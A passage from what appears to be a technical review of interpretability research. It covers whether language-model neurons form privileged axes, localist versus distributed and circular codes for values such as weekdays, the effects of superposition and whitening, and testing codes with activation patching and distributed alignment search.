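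The behaviour was verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their estimated effect on this preference. They kept the top-ranked neurons as a circuit and fixed all others at their average activity. On 40 further pairs, they measured

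$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb and "nothing" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Circuits made of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better ranking method, about 200 inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. This matched the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent hidden states with a few active features. Arora and colleagues found the same advantage of inner neurons over outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

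Information content can't explain the hundredfold difference, because everything the inner neurons contribute to the rest of the model passes through the outputs. But the outputs are not a rotated copy of the inner activities, since $W_{\text{out}}$ stretches some directions and usually maps to a smaller space. The comparison also lacks a control in which the inner activities themselves are randomly rotated. One could easily build this control by rotating the activities after the nonlinearity by $Q$, replacing $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}Q^\top$ so that the model's behaviour stays the same, and ranking the rotated axes in the same way. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that inner neurons are a much sparser basis than outputs, but not that they are sparser than other axes of their own space.

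A neuron that comes after a nonlinearity doesn't necessarily have a simple label either. One neuron in the agreement circuit has positive activity on the English pronoun "it" and negative activity on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another had an automatically generated description about "qualities or categories", but its strongest examples were plural nouns in several languages.

### What randomly rotated axes control for

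A layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a search for the one that best fits a label will always turn up a candidate. The rotated control puts random axes through the same search. Let $X$ be a table of activities with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $s(X)$ be the score of the best-fitting column. The advantage of the neuron axes is then

$$s(X) - \text{average of } s(XQ) \text{ over random rotations } Q.$$

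Two early studies of image networks reached different but compatible results about this advantage. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit and those that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer. The images in each collection appeared to share recognizable themes. *Network Dissection* (2017) used a measurement instead of judgement by eye. It compared the image regions that activated each unit with regions that people had labelled with concepts, and found far fewer concepts with a matching unit after a random rotation. If images of one kind lie close together in a layer, many random directions will collect images of that kind, but a stricter score can still show that single units match concepts better.

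Khosla and Williams later used this distinction to measure how similar two networks are. Their soft matching distance pairs neurons with neurons, so it is small only if the networks' axes match. Measures that allow any rotation can't detect this match. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked whether the tuning of single neurons is arbitrary. According to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, it is not arbitrary for vision and hearing. In both artificial networks and the sensory areas of the brain, the original axes of different systems match one another better than randomly rotated axes do.

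### The residual stream of language models

De Varda and colleagues then ran the same test on twelve language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream, where the architecture gives neurons no special role. For each target, such as a neuron in another model, they used one part of the inputs to find the axis that correlated best with it and another part to measure the correlation. They repeated this with ten random rotations.

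| Target | Mean advantage of neuron axes (correlation) | Comparisons that favour neuron axes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category words ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
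| Ratings of words for the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

Correlations were slightly higher in the neuron axes than in random axes almost everywhere. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the neuron axes and 0.25 in random ones. Squaring these values suggests that a single neuron accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation in its counterpart, and a random axis for roughly 6 percent.

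The random axes gave higher correlations than expected. If hidden states varied equally in all directions of a 1,280-neuron stream, a given direction would typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with a random axis, and the best of 1,280 random axes would reach only about 0.1. The observed 0.25 suggests that the states vary mainly along far fewer directions, which different models share. Most of the match between a neuron and its counterpart may therefore come from these shared directions.

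De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best rotation instead of using a random one. The resulting axes did better than the neuron axes for all twelve models on every target, and by a wide margin when the target was another model or a linguistic feature. One shared rotation did about as well on all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. De Varda and colleagues call the neuron axes "partially canonical". In practice, finding better axes than the neurons requires learning a rotation.

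Differences in scale between neurons can distort such comparisons. Suppose two neurons carry independent signals, the first with ten times the spread of the second, and each target mixes the two signals in random proportions after rescaling them to equal spread. The better neuron's correlation with a target averages 0.90. After a 45-degree rotation, both axes mostly follow the larger signal, and the average for the better axis drops to 0.70. The neurons score higher than the rotated axes even though neither neuron has any special relation to the targets. Outlier neurons like those in the previous section could have this effect. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its hidden states, which have very large norms, had inflated their results. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before rotating would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from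 scale.

Training produces most of the advantage. Across five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. The largest rise came after step 30,000. De Varda and colleagues suspect that the Adam optimizer is responsible. They propose that it could act through residual neurons that receive most of their input from a few inner MLP neurons and so may inherit their tuning. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks force networks to agree even on single-unit axes. Their argument relies on nonlinearities that act on each unit, so it covers the inner neurons but not the residual stream, though inherited tuning would connect the two.

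### BERT without the control

*Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2024) compared single units with whole layers in BERT, an early transformer. The study used 522 short sentences that differed in nine features, such as tense or whether the sentence was a question. One model used the features on which two sentences differed to predict the distance between their hidden states in a whole layer. Separate models did the same for each of the layer's 768 units.

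The whole-layer models did better in every layer. From layer 4 on, the typical unit became harder to predict, while a growing number of exceptional units became almost as predictable as the whole layer. In layer 5, the units fell into four clusters that each depended mainly on one feature (question or statement, type of subject, animacy of the subject, or tense) and a fifth with no clear specialty.

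Rotating a layer preserves all distances between hidden states, so it would change the single-unit results but not the whole-layer result. Jalouzot and colleagues don't report single-unit results for random axes. The omission matters most for the contrast between questions and statements. This feature dominated the distances in every layer, so most random axes would probably respond to it too. Layers 6 to 12 had only a cluster for this feature and a mixed one, which is weak evidence for specialized units. The separate clusters for tense and animacy in layer 5 are stronger evidence, because random axes would tend to mix weaker features with the dominant one.

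### Changing one neuron

Correlations can't show whether a network uses a neuron. Arora and colleagues therefore also intervened on the inner neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for "Texas" and one for "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activities by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer in the direction expected from its label for every group except the one for the concept "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

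They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. Scaling its activity by factors between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" for the Dallas question. The label predicted this effect across many inputs, which is a much harder test of the reading than matching selected examples.

The group results are less conclusive because the researchers selected the neurons by hand and chose a factor between −4 and 4 for each group. A rotated control would also help here. One could move the same layer's activations equally far along random directions and count how often the answer changes in the predicted way. If many of these directions also change the answer from a capital to a state, the effect isn't specific to the selected neurons.

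A circuit can also perform a task well and still misrepresent the model it was extracted from. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are zero. They found that the circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons and residual-stream channels that match natural concepts. The sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, argues that the extraction procedure selects for small size and good task performance, and can yield circuits that work differently from the full model. A neuron can then have the predicted effect in the extracted circuit without having that role in the full model.

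The constraint on weights is a reason to expect localist codes in such models. Copying one variable into another takes far fewer nonzero weights in a localist code than in a distributed one, so limiting the number of nonzero weights breaks the rotational symmetry even in the residual stream.

### When small networks grow localist units

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, studied networks small enough to test on every input they had learned. In the standard setup, a network with one hidden layer sorted 500 binary patterns into ten classes. All members of a class shared a block of ones, and the rest of each pattern was random. They called a hidden neuron localist if its activities for all 50 members of one class did not overlap with its activities for all the other patterns.

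Usually between 0 and 10 percent of the hidden neurons met this strict criterion. Their number fell as the shared block became less reliable, and reached zero when about 40 percent of its ones were missing at random. It also fell sharply when the output was one-hot, although one might expect localist outputs to encourage localist hidden neurons. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few localist units and doesn't develop more if the output layer already provides them.

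Strong dropout had the opposite effect:

| Dropout during training | Mean number of localist neurons |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 |
| 20% | 16.1 |
| 50% | 20.7 |
| 70% | 34.5 |
| 90% | 73.8 |

In the previous section, dropout made a single local detector less reliable than a dense one. That is consistent with the result here because the networks had several localist neurons for each class, about seven on average (73.8 for ten classes). Averaging over seven copies at 50 percent dropout would cut the variance of the response from 1 to 0.14.

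These hidden neurons come directly after a nonlinearity, so their axes matter to the computation. To rule out chance, Gale and colleagues calculate a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ that 50 given patterns would separate from the other 450 in a random ordering. A random ordering is the wrong baseline here because members of a class share a block of ones, so even a random axis orders them far from randomly. Random rotations of the hidden layer would be a fairer comparison.

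### The localist dispute in psychology

Psychologists had argued about such neurons long before language models. Page (2000), in *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology*, defended models with dedicated units for items such as words. He pointed out that a model with units for whole items is localist even if it also contains distributed patterns. Bowers (2009), in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, argued that recordings from single brain cells fit localist models better than the dense patterns that many artificial networks learn. Plaut and McClelland (2010) replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that distributed codes can also include highly selective neurons. They considered the need to specify which entities have their own unit a deeper problem for localist theories.

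A local code holds the same information as any orthogonal rotation of it. Successful decoding from a population is therefore not evidence against localist units, and finding a selective neuron doesn't show that the code holds anything a dense code couldn't.

Selectivity is still evidence about the axes, and the axes matter in a brain because real units have thresholds, as Feldman objected in 1986. Bowers was therefore right to treat recordings from single cells as relevant. How selective those cells are is a separate question. A well-known cell in a human patient responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but the researchers had shown only about 100 images. Gale and colleagues cite a later estimate that between 50 and 150 other images would also have activated it. De Varda and colleagues add that many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several task variables at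 once, so selectivity may differ between brain regions.

Plaut and McClelland's question about entities also applies to dense orthonormal codes. Such a code needs a separate vector for every value, just as a local code needs a separate neuron, and in both cases someone has to specify the values. Only codes with overlapping patterns avoid a fixed list of values, because a new item's pattern can partly resemble those of several old ones. Their Gram matrix differs from that of a local code, so no rotation can turn them into a local code. Much of the disagreement is therefore about overlap, and counting active neurons can't settle it.

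The operations also limit which codes are possible. Gale and colleagues cite work by Bowers and others in which networks learned localist codes when they had to keep several items active at once. With linear units, a dense orthonormal code would work equally well, since dot products can separate patterns that have been added together. But the activity of a sigmoid or ReLU unit can't be negative, and neither can a brain cell's firing rate. If two such patterns are orthogonal, no neuron can be active in both, because it would add a positive amount to their dot product that no other neuron could cancel. Each item must then have its own neuron or group of neurons, unless later connections subtract a baseline so that activity below it counts as negative. Whether an orthogonal code in a brain has to be localist thus depends on how the receiving neurons process their input.

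## Recognising values that are not coded orthonormally

If the patterns for different values overlap, the code's Gram matrix differs from that of a local code, and the form of the difference indicates the kind of code. To get this matrix from a trained model, researchers average the hidden states of many inputs that share a value, subtract the mean of these averages, and take dot products. The subtraction, known as centring, removes whatever all the states have in common. It also changes what an orthonormal code looks like. If $d$ orthonormal vectors $f_1, \dots, f_d$ have the mean $m$, then

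$$(f_j - m)\cdot(f_k - m) = \begin{cases} 1 - \tfrac{1}{d} & \text{if } j = k \\ -\tfrac{1}{d} & \text{if } j \neq k \end{cases}$$

and every pair has a cosine of $-1/(d-1)$. The centred vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, the figure that continues the series of equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron. For seven values, the cosine is −0.17 for every pair. For two values it is −1, but any two vectors are opposite after centring, so the angles reveal nothing about a variable with only two values.

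### Values on a circle

Suppose that a network places the seven weekdays at equal steps around a circle. The cosine is then 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. (Three values on a circle form an equilateral triangle, which is also a regular simplex, so this comparison needs at least four values.)

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder features and found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with weekdays or months in calendar order. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They replaced the circle coordinates of "Monday" with those of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state,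 so the circle carries enough information for the model to identify the day. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, even though it has the circles.

A plot of a circle doesn't show how far the full code is from orthonormal. Such plots use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the states vary most. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived what the other directions contain if the Gram matrix depends only on the number of steps $\Delta$ between two values. The code is then a stack of circles in separate planes. One step along the week covers one seventh of a turn on the first circle, two sevenths on the second and three sevenths on the third. The cosine between two days is

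$$c(\Delta) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{3} a_k^2 \cos(2\pi k \Delta / 7)}{\sum_{k=1}^{3} a_k^2},$$

where $a_k$ is proportional to the radius of circle $k$.

| $a_1^2 : a_2^2 : a_3^2$ | 1 day apart | 2 days apart | 3 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 : 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 : 1/4 : 1/9 | 0.34 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| 1.1 : 1 : 1 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The first row is a pure circle and the last is the orthonormal code. The third row is nearly orthonormal, but its first circle is slightly larger than the others, so a two-dimensional PCA plot would show a perfect heptagon. That plot would capture only 35 percent of the variation between days.

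Karkada and colleagues trace the radii to the training text. Months that are close in the calendar occur together more often than distant ones. If this tendency falls off exponentially with distance, then for a cycle with many values

$$a_k^2 \approx \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2k^2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how far the tendency reaches. A long reach gives the proportions in the table's second row, and a very short one makes the radii nearly equal, so the code approaches the orthonormal one. The predicted Gram matrices closely matched those of word embeddings and of a large language model. In word embeddings, the circle of months even survived the deletion of every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language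 models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. In these terms, orthonormal values are the most symmetric case, in which every pair of values occurs together equally often.

A circle could also mean that the model tracks a continuous quantity, with the weekdays as seven points on it. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found it small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the direction that separates early from late times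 changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that left the day uncertain mostly moved the state towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the two candidate days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. The weekday code therefore behaves like a discrete variable with seven values, even though its vectors aren't orthonormal. Gupta and colleagues also found that the preceding text shifts all seven days together. Subtracting a separate mean for each context reduced the scatter within a day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, so subtracting a single overall mean can make a code look much noisier than it is.

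Networks trained only on modular arithmetic also learn circular codes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered small transformers that add numbers modulo a fixed number, such as 113. These networks turn addition into rotation around circles, which was confirmed by removing individual frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they used three to eight frequencies. With five equally strong frequencies, the codes for 113 numbers occupy ten dimensions, and the cosine between two codes is typically about ±0.3. Neighbouring numbers need not have similar codes, so the Gram matrix can look like noise until the pairs are sorted by difference, which shows that all pairs with the same difference have the same cosine. In later work, one-layer networks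 without attention learned all the available frequencies. If those are equally strong, the code is orthonormal, so the task alone doesn't determine the geometry.

The geometry also does not determine the computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found circles for weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted the intermediate result into a plain addition prompt, the model often answered 14 and never named a month. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which show that a model reads the starting day or month from the circle but do not show that it finds the answer by moving around the circle.

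With a purely circular code, a network can still read the value by taking the largest dot product, but the margin over the second largest falls from 1 to 0.38. Seven vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so no linear map can turn them into seven one-hot vectors. Conditions that accept several values also fail, as they can with any overlapping patterns. On the circle, the key for "Monday or Thursday" has a dot product of 0.10 with Monday and 0.40 with Tuesday, so the hand-built transformer would rank Tuesday, which it should reject, above Monday.

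### Categories and families

Related values can form clusters instead of a cycle. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe simple categories as simplices and hierarchies as right angles. In their account, the step from a general concept to a more specific one is orthogonal to the general concept's vector:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

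They tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the language model Gemma. Park and colleagues later added LLaMA-3.

A simplex in this sense need not be regular. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, whatever its edge lengths, so a simplex alone is no evidence of orthonormal values. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports triangles and tetrahedra for small groups of related languages. The distances between the languages are more informative than these shapes, because they reflect how similar the languages are, whereas orthonormal values would all be equally far apart. Regular simplices do occur at the last layer of classification networks, where the average states of the classes converge to them during training, a phenomenon called neural collapse. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared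 Geometry* (2026), later theoretical work found a similar structure in next-token prediction.

A hierarchy can also be an orthonormal code for two variables. Suppose that the vectors for dog, cat, robin and owl are each the sum of a family vector (mammal or bird) and a species vector, and that all the family and species vectors are equally long and orthogonal to one another. Dog and cat then have a cosine of 0.5, and dog and robin have a cosine of 0. After centring, these cosines are 0.2 and −0.6, whereas four orthonormal values would all have pairwise cosines of −0.33. The code looks non-orthonormal if "species" is treated as the only variable. With "family" as a second variable, the dot product still counts the variables on which two animals agree, which is one out of two for dog and cat. Blocks of similar values are a reason to look for a second variable before rejecting a rotated local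 code.

### Which dot product to use

Park and colleagues don't use the ordinary dot product. A language model scores a possible next word $y$ by the dot product of a context vector $\lambda(x)$ with a word vector $\gamma(y)$. For any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\gamma_0$, the replacements

$$g(y) = A\,(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

change all the scores for a given context by the same amount. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The outputs therefore can't determine the angle between two word vectors. Park and colleagues settle the choice with what they call a causal inner product. In their explicit example, as *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* explains, $\gamma_0$ is the mean word vector and $A = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$,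 where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary. This transformation, called whitening, gives the word vectors the same spread in every direction.

Whitening makes right angles common. If vectors are spread evenly over $N$ dimensions, the cosine of a typical pair is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, or 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. The hierarchical relation then follows almost automatically for averages of word vectors. Let $P$ be the average of $n$ orthonormal vectors and $C$ the average of any $m$ of them. Then

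$$P \cdot C = \frac{m}{nm} = \frac{1}{n} = P \cdot P,$$

so $P \cdot (C - P) = 0$. A random handful of animal words passes this test as well as the mammals do. The LessWrong post *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models* raises the same objection from experiments, in which the orthogonality appeared even where it shouldn't. Comparison with random word groups is therefore essential for this kind of evidence.

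The right dot product depends on the part of the network being tested. In the residual stream, normalization divides each state by its ordinary length, so the ordinary dot product is the natural choice. Inside an attention head, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the key weights by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves the head's function unchanged. Models that rotate queries and keys to encode position allow fewer such changes, but still more than rotations alone. These changes can alter the angle between two keys but not the score of a query against a key. A test of whether a head matches equal values should therefore use its query-key scores for every pair of values, not the cosines between its keys.

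### More values than dimensions

A space with $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ orthonormal vectors. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that $n > N$ unit vectors can have:

$$\max_{j \neq k} |\cos(f_j, f_k)| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-N}{N(n-1)}}.$$

For 100 values in 50 dimensions, the bound is about 0.10. The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. They add up to $n$, the sum of the diagonal, and at most $N$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/N$. This sum of squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes $n$, which leaves at least $n^2/N - n$ for the squares of the other $n(n-1)$ entries. The average of these squares is therefore at least the square of the bound, and the largest is at least as big as the average.

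Random vectors do considerably worse. With 100 of them in 50 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between any two is typically about 0.5. The weekday circle has the smallest average squared cosine possible for seven vectors in two dimensions, although its largest absolute cosine is 0.90, compared with a bound of 0.65. The average squared cosine therefore can't distinguish a circle from other dense packings, but the order of the cosines can.

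Codes with more features than dimensions use superposition in the narrower sense described in the background section. Overlap causes few errors when a state holds a single value, because the correct unit vector has a dot product of 1 with the state and every other vector has less. When a state holds many variables, the interference between them adds up. With random vectors in 1,000 dimensions and 20 variables, the typical error in a reading is $\sqrt{19/1000} \approx 0.14$. With 200 variables it is 0.45, and at least one of a hundred wrong values will often score higher than the right one.

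Lu (2020), in *Quasi-Orthonormal Encoding for Machine Learning Applications*, deliberately uses such overlap to replace one-hot vectors for categorical variables with many values. The encoding assigns each value a unit vector, keeps the absolute cosine between any two vectors below $\varepsilon$, and decodes by choosing the value whose vector has the largest dot product with the output. Lu cites a guarantee that $N$ dimensions can hold at least $e^{N\varepsilon^2}$ such vectors. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee is useless in 50 dimensions, where it gives fewer than two vectors, but in 4,096 dimensions it gives about $6 \times 10^{17}$. In a test on handwritten digits, a network reached an accuracy of 97.7 percent with one-hot outputs, 97.5 percent with seven-dimensional outputs and 95.9 percent with four-dimensional ones. The seven-dimensional vectors came from a set of 28 whose largest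 absolute cosine is one third, exactly the Welch bound.

Trained networks don't necessarily space values so evenly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that features which rarely occur together tend to share the same few dimensions. Values of one variable never occur together, so a network with too few dimensions would probably put them in a small subspace and keep different variables nearly orthogonal. Engels and colleagues similarly propose that language models have many low-dimensional features in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Features that do occur together can also form regular patterns. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to compress word lists from internet text. Correlated words formed clusters and cycles, especially with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so a circle is compatible with superposition.

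### Independent but skewed vectors

If a layer has enough dimensions, the value vectors can be linearly independent without being orthonormal. An invertible linear map then turns them into one-hot vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) from the section on constructing the codes are an example, with the map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.33 \\ 0 & 1.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $A$ loses no information, but the two codes tolerate different amounts of noise. The original vectors are 0.63 apart, and the one-hot vectors are 1.41 apart. A disturbance of length 0.32 can therefore move a state halfway to the other value in the original code, compared with 0.71 in the one-hot code. Applying $A$ to a disturbed state doesn't improve the tolerance, because it stretches the disturbance along with the signal. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99, the map to one-hot vectors can amplify the noise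 in each reading by a factor of seven.

Comparisons between values also change. The dot product of value 1 with value 2 is 0.8 in the skewed code. To reproduce this in the one-hot code, the network has to place the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

between its query and its key. The equivalent local network thus treats the two values as an 80 percent match. Unequal lengths have a similar effect, which cosines conceal. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2) are orthogonal, but value 2 matches itself with a score of 4 and value 1 matches itself with a score of 1. One should therefore also check the diagonal of the Gram matrix.

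Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, notes that a model which uses category vectors only through a weighted sum makes the same predictions after any invertible map if its weights change to match. Linear equivalence is therefore enough for claims about such a readout, but claims about angles, distances or dot-product matching require orthogonal equivalence, up to a common scale factor.

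Linear equivalence is also much easier to find. Arnal and colleagues point out that randomly drawn vectors are almost certainly linearly independent if there are at least as many dimensions as vectors. In a stream of thousands of neurons, the vectors for twelve arbitrary words would be as likely to meet this condition as those for the twelve months.

Whitening the value vectors themselves makes this problem worse. Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ centred value vectors that span $n-1$ dimensions, the most possible after centring. Whitening them within those dimensions gives $Y = X\,(X^\top X/n)^{-1/2}$, and

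$$YY^\top = n\,X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top = nI - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where the inverses apply only within the span of $X$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The matrix has $n-1$ on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so every cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, the value for orthonormal vectors. Whitening therefore restores equal lengths and equal angles for any set of values in general position, including nonsense categories. It fails only if the vectors are dependent, as on a pure circle.

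Success after whitening shows that a linear map can separate the values, but it does not show whether the network's own geometry resembles a local code. The same limit applies to the hypotheses of Smolensky and colleagues, which also allow a linear map before the fit. The test is stronger if it uses combinations of values that were held out when fitting the map, such as some of the 84 weekday-month pairs. A map fitted on the other pairs should also work on these if the code adds a vector for the day to one for the month, but not if each pair has its own unrelated vector.

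| Pattern observed | Code indicated | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths, all cosines $-1/(d-1)$ after centring | Orthonormal values | A rotation or reflection gives centred one-hot values |
| Cosines depend only on distance around a cycle | One or more circles | Values are distinguishable; no rotation to one-hot unless all circles are equally strong |
| Blocks of similar values | Hierarchy, perhaps a second variable | A rotated local code for two variables, if dot products count agreements |
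| Small, scattered cosines; more values than dimensions | Superposition | Approximate separation, which worsens as a state holds more variables |
| Unequal cosines or lengths, independent vectors | Skewed code | An invertible linear map to one-hot values, with different distances |
| Equal cosines only after whitening the values | Any independent code | Linear readability only |

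## Testing whether the model uses the code

If the value vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, someone with access to the hidden states could read the values, but the network itself may not use them. A layer can contain a perfect orthonormal code for x even if no later weight depends on it, for example because an earlier layer used x and the residual stream carried it forward. To find out whether the network uses the code, researchers have to change the value in the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly.

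### Swapping part of a hidden state

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the base's hidden state with the same part of the source's, and lets the network finish its computation. If neurons 1 and 2 hold x, replacing their values should make the network behave as if it had received the source's x and the base's y. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the output matches this prediction.

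The four-neuron example from the section on constructing the codes shows how swapping neurons can fail. The base is (1, 1) and the source is (2, 2). In the local code, copying neurons 1 and 2 from the source turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0), the state for (2, 1), as predicted. In the fully distributed code, the two states are (0.85, 1.13, 0, 0) and (−1.13, 0.85, 0, 0), and copying any set of neurons fails to produce the state for (2, 1). Neurons 3 and 4 are 0 in both states, so they stay at 0 after any swap. The role vectors of x and y then read out the same pattern, so both variables get the same value. A researcher who tried all 16 sets of neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable x.

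The solution is to rotate both states, swap coordinates there, and rotate the result back:

$$h' = U^\top\big[(I-P)\,U b + P\,U s\big]$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are the hidden states of the base and the source, $U$ is an orthogonal matrix, and $P$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and zeros elsewhere. With $U = I$, this is the ordinary swap of neurons. With $U = Q^\top$, which converts the distributed code back to the local one, swapping the two coordinates for x gives (−0.14, 0.99, −0.99, −0.14), the distributed state for (2, 1).

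Rearranging the formula gives

$$h' = b + U^\top P U\,(s - b),$$

where $U^\top PU$ projects onto the subspace reserved for x. For a tensor product representation with orthonormal role vectors, this is the update that Smolensky and colleagues use to overwrite a value without a clean-up step, with the new value taken from the source.

Rotating the coordinates within the x block changes $U$ but not the projection. A successful swap therefore identifies the subspace of a variable but not the vectors for its values, which could be one-hot, dense or arranged on a circle. However, if the vectors of two variables aren't orthogonal, the intrusion that Smolensky analyzed affects swaps as well as readings. A swap along the first vector also transfers part of the difference in the second variable, and no other direction in their plane swaps the first variable alone. A network that only picks the nearest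 value may still tolerate the error.

### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows $U$ in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it by gradient descent. They illustrate the need for it with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer turns the inputs by 20 degrees:

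$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

If neuron 1 held p and neuron 2 held q, copying neuron 1's value from a source input with p = q = 1 into a base input with p = 0 and q = 1 would change the answer to "true". But the two neurons' values then sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to p and q, and every swap of these coordinates gives the predicted answer.

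One counterexample refutes a claim of perfect alignment but hardly lowers the accuracy. Of the 16 possible base-source pairs for neuron 1, only this one fails, which gives a neuron-level accuracy of 94 percent. A network that always answered "false" would reach 75 percent, so an interchange accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score.

DAS looks for the rotation that minimizes

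$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{CE}\big(\hat{y}(h'),\; y^*\big),$$

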